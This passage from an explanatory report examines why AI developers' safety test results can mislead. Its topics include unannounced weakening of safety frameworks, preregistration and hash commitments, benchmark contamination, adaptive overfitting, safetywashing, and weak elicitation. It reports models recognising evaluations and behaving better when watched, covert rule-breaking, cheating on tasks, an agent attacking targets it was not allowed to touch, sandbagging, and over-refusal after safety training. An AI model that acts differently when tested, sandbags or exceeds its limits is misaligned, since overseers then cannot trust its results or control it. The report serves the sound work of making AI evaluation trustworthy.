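Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. Developers had published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post, for eight of the revisions. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to properly identify 252 of them (64%). For 134 of the 252, the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The other 118 (30% of the 392) did not appear in the account at all.

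Across all 12 revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where developers published an account of the changes, they failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, illustrated its threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced this with an increase over "historical rates", without giving a number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

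Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with an edited one without giving the new file a new version label. Two of those replacements were material.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Zhu used AI models to help code the changes and check the coding, and no second person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. When two other models recoded a sample, they classified 52% and 55% of changes as not properly identified, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. Both still classified most changes as weakenings. The study also cannot establish why developers left changes out, and changelog writers may simply concentrate on what is new.

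SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the developer can leave individual changes out of its justification. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and state its direction. A redline, which marks every edit in the full text, would at least show readers where the text changed. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

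### Fixing the plan before the test

Three records would make selective reporting much harder: a test plan dated before testing begins, a list of every run, and evidence that the tested and released versions match.

A plan for the hacking test would specify the checkpoint, tasks, exact prompts, tools, computing budget, number of runs and threshold, and how to count refusals and cheating. Vaccaro's template for AI experiments covers most of these details, along with a history of pilot tests. Without that history, a developer could try 15 prompts and register only the one that produced the lowest score.

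A list of runs lets readers combine the results. In the ten hacking tests, the model attempted 400 tasks in all, and its average score would be close to 20% with a standard error of 2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 24%, which is above the 15% threshold, so one lucky score below the threshold would no longer reassure readers. However, the list is only useful if it is complete, and a developer that runs tests on its own computers can leave some out.

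Researchers have already used registered plans to test AI models. For *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, researchers developed their tests on four models and froze the tasks and scoring software. They then ran other models and read each one's results once, after all the runs had finished. They labelled later runs on two Claude models exploratory and left them out of the main results.

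*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) followed a similar rule for mistakes. If the researchers found a flaw in a criterion after running an experiment, they left the original plan unchanged as the record for that experiment. They kept the plan in git, which records each change to a set of files. But the owner of a git record can rewrite its history, including the dates, so the record is stronger evidence if someone outside the project holds a copy.

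*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an analysis plan registered for models that did not exist yet. The researchers piloted their method on 14 existing models, filed the final plan with AsPredicted, an outside registry, on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that companies released afterwards. They could not have tried out the analysis on those models first. A developer can test its own model long before release, so for the same protection it would have to register its plan before it had a checkpoint worth testing.

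### Committing to an unpublished plan

A developer may not want to publish a plan in advance, with good reason, if the plan could reveal an unreleased product or describe hacking methods. A cryptographic hash would let the developer prove later that it had not changed the plan, without showing the plan to anyone beforehand.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

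The developer writes its plan, adds a long random number to the end of the file, and computes the file's hash. It publishes the hash or sends it to a registry that records the date. After the tests, it releases the file, so anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one on record. If the developer has since changed the threshold from 15% to 20%, the two hashes will not match.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the plan. Suppose they knew everything in it except the threshold, which had to be a whole number between 1% and 100%. Without the random number, they could hash all 100 possible plans and see which one matched. A long random number leaves far too many possibilities to try.

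A matching hash proves that the plan existed by the recorded date and has not changed since, but the developer may already have run the tests by then. The developer could also register ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one its model passed, or never reveal a plan at all. A registry could prevent this selective disclosure by linking every hash to a particular model and test, publishing the number of hashes each developer has registered, and setting a deadline for releasing each plan.

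Hashes can also help show whether a released model is the version that was tested. A developer could include a hash of the weights it tested in its model report. If it releases the weights, anyone can check them against the report. If customers can use the model only through the company's servers, someone with access to those servers would have to check. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting service Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents, so the idea is practical. But a hash of the weights would not cover system prompts or filters, which need a separate record.

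### Why exploratory testing is harder to register

Some safety tests depend on discoveries nobody can plan for. A red-teamer may notice an odd answer, follow up with a new prompt, and find a way to make the model help with an attack. Elicitation also improves through trial and error. If a developer had to keep to its original prompts, it might have to report a low score even after learning that a better prompt would double it.

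Vaccaro proposes that researchers explore freely, label those results as exploratory, and then confirm any important finding in a new registered test. A plan can also include rules for changing course. For example, testers could commit to doubling the model's computing budget if it solves fewer than 5% of the tasks in a pilot. Vaccaro also considers the objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She argues that such experiments need it more, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one.

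Registration of danger tests matters most when a developer wants to claim that its model is safe. If a tester finds a prompt that reliably gets a model to break into a computer, the model has that ability, however many other prompts failed first. A developer should not be able to dismiss the finding because the prompt was not in the plan. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have stopped too soon or left a successful attempt out of the results. For open-ended testing, the developer could register the number of testers, their skills, the hours they will work and their tools, and let them choose the prompts.

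## Training a model to do well on the tests

Even if a developer publishes every run of a registered test and releases the exact version it tested, the score can mislead if the developer trained the model to do well on that particular test. The training data may contain the test questions (contamination), or material so similar that the model learns the style of the questions rather than the skill or behaviour they are meant to test. The developer may also keep adjusting and retesting the model until it does well on that one set of questions. Any of these can happen by accident, because much training data comes from the public internet, where researchers also post their tests, and because developers use test scores to decide what to change next.

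Training a model to do well on tests of refusal or misbehaviour can make it look safer. On a hacking test, where a developer wants a low score, contamination would raise the score, but repeatedly adjusting the model could push it below a threshold.

### Test questions in the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had published in 2024. Each task describes a fault in real open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tasks came from public code, which many AI developers use for training.

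OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

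Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected any fix that did not use a particular function name the task never mentioned. Others checked for features the task had not asked for.

Contamination helps a model pass faulty tests. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A skilled programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

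OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, 16% of the full set. If none of them can be passed without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks, since the sound ones could supply at most 70. Contamination was rarer than in the older test, so it may not explain those points. Some of the broken tasks had such lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

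Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because they do not have the training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of company transparency, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

### Training on material that resembles the test

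Removing the exact test questions from the training data does not solve the problem if similar ones remain. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model then learns to react to cues in the wording, including harmless ones. A model trained this way might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. For the same reason, it could refuse harmful requests that sound like its training examples but answer one in unfamiliar wording.

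*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports such a failure in a model fine-tuned to give refusals informed by psychology. The model did well on requests like those in its training data. But on the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, which have the same sentence patterns as harmless ones, it refused only 17%, down from 59% before fine-tuning. A report that gave only the results on familiar requests would have presented the fine-tuned model as an improvement.

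The researchers also disclosed that their training data contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, another safety test. Even if the model refused all 37 only because it had seen them, the overlap could have raised its refusal rate on the 440 prompts by at most about 8 percentage points. Few developers disclose enough for readers to make this calculation.

A model can get a perfect score and still have a similar weakness. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both scored 100% when a harmful request appeared in one piece, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments. The training also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests in XSTest from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% in the safety-trained versions.

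Testers can look for this kind of narrow learning by rewording a test without changing its meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases, because a small change of wording can turn an answer into a refusal. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models tools with either harmful or harmless names. A model that avoids a tool only when the tool's name sounds alarming may be reacting to the name rather than to what the tool does.

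Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 published harmful requests but only 70 of 100 reworded ones. The gap is 25 points, with a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rewordings might be harder to understand, so testers should also check that people judge them equally harmful.

### Repeated testing against the same questions

A developer can overfit a model to a test, fitting it to the particular questions, even without seeing them. The developer can learn a little about the answers from each score and combine what it learns over many attempts. This is called adaptive overfitting because each new attempt depends on earlier results.

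*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. Suppose a participant submits 100 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set gets about half the questions right, but some do slightly better by luck. The participant keeps the sets that got at least half right and takes a majority vote on each question. On average, these sets agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting answers would be right about 57% of the time on this test, but only 50% of the time on new questions.

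| Sets of random answers | Expected score of the best set | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

Picking the best of several finished variants of a model is like picking the best set in this table. The gain soon levels off as the number of variants grows, while the majority vote keeps improving because it uses information from many scores.

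#### How fast the error can grow

If a developer chooses all its models before seeing any scores, a standard bound limits how far those scores can stray from the truth. For k models and a test of n independent questions,

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Here ε is the error as a fraction, so 0.05 means 5 percentage points. Because ε² is in the exponent, a small increase in ε can offset a large increase in k. The largest error is therefore roughly proportional to √((log k) ÷ n).

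The bound no longer holds when earlier scores influence later models, because those models then depend on the test questions. Blum and Hardt use the voting attack to prove that the error in this case can grow as √(k ÷ n).

For n = 1,000 and k = 100, √((ln 100) ÷ 1,000) is about 0.07 for tests chosen in advance, and √(100 ÷ 1,000) is about 0.32 for adaptive testing. Both figures omit constants, so they are useful for comparing how the error grows with k, but not for estimating its size. If the developer runs 1,000 tests instead of 100, the figure for tests chosen in advance rises only to 0.08, but the figure for adaptive testing rises to 1.

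Overfitting can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 random variables. The analyst looked for variables that seemed related to the labels in the training data and checked each one against a holdout set of 10,000 examples. She then combined the 500 most promising variables and tested the combination on the same holdout set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%, although no method could average better than 50% on new data.

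Ordinary competition does not always produce such large errors. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on the machine learning competition website Kaggle, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public scores came from 3,600 test items, and the final ranking from 8,400 others. The two sets of scores differed no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people may avoid overfitting if they use a test only to check whether a new attempt clearly beats their previous best. But a disclosure law must also deal with developers who try to exploit the test.

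### Limiting what each score reveals

A tester can allow many attempts if each one reveals little about the hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout method called Thresholdout. The developer practices on one set of questions, and the tester keeps another set hidden. Whenever the developer submits a model, the tester compares its average scores on the two sets.

Suppose the tester uses a threshold of 4 points, and a model scores 60% on the practice questions. If it scores 58% on the hidden ones, the tester reports 60%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 50% on the hidden questions, the tester reports 50% plus or minus a small random amount. The tester also adds random noise to the threshold so the developer cannot work out the hidden score by making tiny changes. Once the gap has exceeded the threshold a fixed number of times,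 the tester stops answering.

The noise limits how much any one hidden question can affect what the developer learns. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set. For a given level of accuracy, the number of tests a holdout set can support grows exponentially with the size of the set, provided few of those tests reveal overfitting.

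Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If the previous best is 60% and the margin is 2 points, the Ladder reports 60% again for a new model that scores 61%. For one that scores 64.3%, it reports 64%, because it also rounds to a multiple of the margin. With the Ladder, most of the random answers in the voting attack would reveal almost nothing.

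With the Ladder, the worst error grows roughly as the cube root of (log k) ÷ n. Again ignoring constants, that gives about 0.17 for 1,000 questions and 100 tests, compared with 0.32 for ordinary adaptive testing. With 10,000 tests, the Ladder's figure rises only to about 0.21.

A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed to keep the error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator would therefore have to count all of a company's submissions together, including those from its subsidiaries.

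If later training made a model more dangerous, the Ladder would keep showing its earlier, safer score, so the tester would have to record every result privately and act on the bad ones. Both methods also assume that the questions are independent samples of whatever the test is meant to measure. Fifty handmade hacking tasks are a small sample, and several may depend on the same trick.

### When a safety score mainly measures ability

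A developer can also improve some safety scores just by making its model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting such gains as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's ability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

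| Test | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as people would judge it | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −50% |
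| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely related to general ability as those two sections are to each other. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score, and describe the increase as a safety improvement without having done any safety work.

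An improvement on a safety test can be valuable even if scores on the test correlate highly with ability. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes may well be safer for someone asking about medicines, but the same increase in ability could also make it more useful to an attacker. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with ability, but warn that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good.

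Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent tests give mixed results. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation can depend on how testers calculate the score. It studied R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The test's main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

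F1 also rewards a model that does not distinguish between safe and unsafe records at all. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. A developer could therefore raise a weak model's score by training it to always answer "unsafe".

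A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another test in the study, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes and counts a lower result as safer. A model that attempts the task but fails can therefore score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison, but on R-Judge it labelled 96% of safe records as unsafe. The study does not establish whether caution or incompetence explains its AgentHarm score.

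*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from inability in AI agents that operate phones by looking only at cases in which a model took a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 53.0% and 52.8% on ordinary phone tasks. When they acted at a risky moment, Claude made the safe choice 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. Across eight models, ability had a correlation of 0.91 with taking a relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing safely.

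### What private test questions can fix

A private holdout set prevents contamination as long as its questions stay private. If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record the questions and use them in later training. Someone also has to write new questions when the old ones leak or stop being useful. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, though it acknowledges this takes a lot of resources.

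Private questions can also measure something slightly different from the public ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this problem at Stanford with a computer simulation of six AI companies, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. The companies invested in research, safety and products, partly in response to their scores. User satisfaction depended on the models' true abilities, weighted by what each group needed.

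When language models made the companies' decisions, switching every benchmark from public to private questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark was mainly about medical knowledge, but its private questions gave more credit for general reasoning. The companies had invested heavily in reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose even though their models were no better at meeting users' needs.

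This result depends on the researchers' assumption that private questions would weight abilities differently from public ones. When they gave both sets the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. Starting with a different set of benchmarks also changed which gaps widened. Dave and colleagues state that the simulation "predicts no real market", and it leaves out the tests of dangerous abilities that developers run internally. It does suggest that a regulator commissioning a private hacking test should check that the hidden tasks require the same skills as the attacks it is worried about.

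## Weak testing, and models that recognise a test

An honest developer can keep its test questions private, register its plan and publish every run, and still get a low score from a dangerous model because it tested the model weakly. A hacking test counts only the attacks that the model completes with the time, tools and attempts it is given. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently than it would for a customer.

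### How weak testing lowers a score

Under-elicitation happens when a test fails to bring out abilities a model has. Suppose the invented developer's model could solve 30 of the 50 hacking tasks when used by a skilled attacker with plenty of money. That is 60%, above the developer's 50% threshold.

A small computing budget can hide much of this ability. A model uses tokens as it reads, reasons and runs commands, and an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure even if the model was one command away from breaking in. Allowing only one attempt also lowers the score of a model that succeeds only some of the time. Poor tools can lower it too, because a model that can't run code can't check whether its attack works.

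Refusals can distort the score even more. If the model refuses 30 of the 50 tasks and solves 12 of the other 20, it scores 24%, although it solved 60% of the tasks it attempted. The refused tasks may have been harder, so 60% isn't a sound estimate of its ability either. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's framework that calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available. The framework treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

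### How much scores rise with more effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much a model's scores depend on its token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers to each task. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued.

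| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
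| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks already had generous token budgets, which may be why raising them added little. The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems and 11.7 points is between one and two of them.

Repeated attempts made a larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, the share of questions solved rose from about 25% on the first attempt to about 50% after further attempts. Without that feedback, it rose from about 24% to 33%. Ordinary users of a question-answering model don't get such feedback, but a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. A hacking test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback could therefore make a model seem much safer than it is.

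McFadyen and colleagues also used two sets of hacking tests. On one, which had 71 tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Large token budgets generally helped newer models solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A test with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore underestimate what this year's can do, which makes the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models riskier.

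### Weak effort and honest limits

A low budget doesn't prove that a developer wanted a low score, because large tests are expensive and nobody knows in advance which prompt or tool will help most. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of general assistant tasks, notes that published scores reflect both the model's ability and the effect of its scaffolding. METR acknowledges the same limit and treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

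Researchers can fail to find a model's worst-case abilities even when they are trying to. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to draw out a model's full biological and hacking abilities in order to judge the risk of releasing its weights. The researchers warned that their training data may have been too small and too narrow, since experts have to prepare it carefully. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack. A developer that wanted a low score could give the same reasons for a weak test.

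Two comparisons would help a reader judge the effort. One is between the developer's tests of danger and its tests of general ability. If it allowed 50 million tokens per task when measuring programming and 1 million when measuring hacking, it would need to explain the difference. The other is between the score at the full budget and the score at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast a score is still rising:

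slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the invented model scored 37% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million, the slope would be 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. If that trend continued, an attacker with ten times as many tokens could reach the 50% threshold. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point as weak growth, but better tools or extra training might still raise the score even when the curve is flat.

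### What the EU Code asks of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU Code's safety chapter, requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests fine-tuning the model and adjusting its computing budget, tools, scaffolding and prompts.

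It also sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test the model the way customers will probably use it. A developer that plans to sell a programming agent with a command line can't rely on a hacking test in which the model had no command line. Under Appendix 3.4, testers also need the engineering resources to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

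The first standard is hard to apply because the Code does not specify how skilled or well funded a misuser might be. It describes outside attackers who might target a developer's systems more precisely, as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A similar description of misusers would let a regulator check whether a developer's hacking test had used a realistic budget.

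The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, checked eight developers' disclosures about models from 2025 against Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods. For example, Google reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests, and OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking challenges. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

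Those five companies may have used good methods without describing them, and Meta had not signed the Code. Even the more open companies left gaps. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 report that testers had used specially trained versions of the model, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but it did not specify which of these each test had used, so a reader could not tell whether a particular low score came from a version that refused some of the tasks.

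### How Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test

More thorough testing doesn't solve the problem if the product behaves differently during the test. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where they were driven on rollers in a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the test. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect in ordinary driving.

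Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the work. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both cars had met it in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

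After the road tests found excess pollution, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the test-recognising software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States as part of a settlement worth $4.3 billion.

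Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to recognise a test, so investigators could look for that code, the people who wrote it and the managers who knew about it. An AI developer could also arrange for its model to behave differently in tests. But a model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from signs that a situation is artificial. There may then be no such code to find, and the developer may not know how the model will react. The developer is still responsible for its claims. If it knows that a model recognises a test, presenting good behaviour in that test as proof of safety would be misleading.

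### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported the results of training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. The share of test runs with such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the fall could therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour outside them.

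OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found more of this awareness a year later. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days to test the model, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends).

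Newer models appear to recognise tests even more often. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can recognise a test without saying so in what it writes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests was significant but did not always appear in writing. Measures of awareness can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another Anthropic report, notes that one measure showed more stated awareness than in recent models, while another suggested the opposite.

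Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models, using a method that cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

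### What recognition does to a result

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of test samples and misbehaves in a share m of all of them, its rate of misbehaviour in the unrecognised samples is

m ÷ (1 − r)

If m is 1% and the model recognises half the samples (r = 50%), the corrected rate is 2%, which is not much worse than the published result. If the model recognises 95% of them, the rate is 20%. The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on how often the model recognises a test without saying so in writing. Even the corrected rate describes real use only if the unrecognised samples resemble real use.

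An outside experiment suggests that this effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour in Opus 4.8.

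Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respected warnings during tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

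The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

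The UK AI Security Institute had a related problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the result is weaker evidence of real danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that treats simulated targets as harmless is still dangerous if it can mistake a real target for a simulated one.

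#### Testing on realistic tasks

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. OpenAI replayed part of each of 54,218 internal programming tasks, then had Astra continue while another model simulated the tool responses. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than in the original records (0.76%). Automated checks flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 runs, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

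OpenAI then removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might explain some of it. When a separate model had to pick the genuine record from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect.

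Artificial tests give weaker support. In one, OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut near very difficult hacking problems. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI says this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. It has since added that a zero rate does not prove Astra would respect every limit in real use.

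### Whether testers can detect sandbagging

Most of these measurements concern how a model behaves. On a test of what a model can do, the worry is that it will recognise the test and deliberately score low, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges that testers who see only a model's actions would struggle to tell sandbagging from a lack of ability.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied this problem in a blinded exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they scored lower on certain tests than they could have. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

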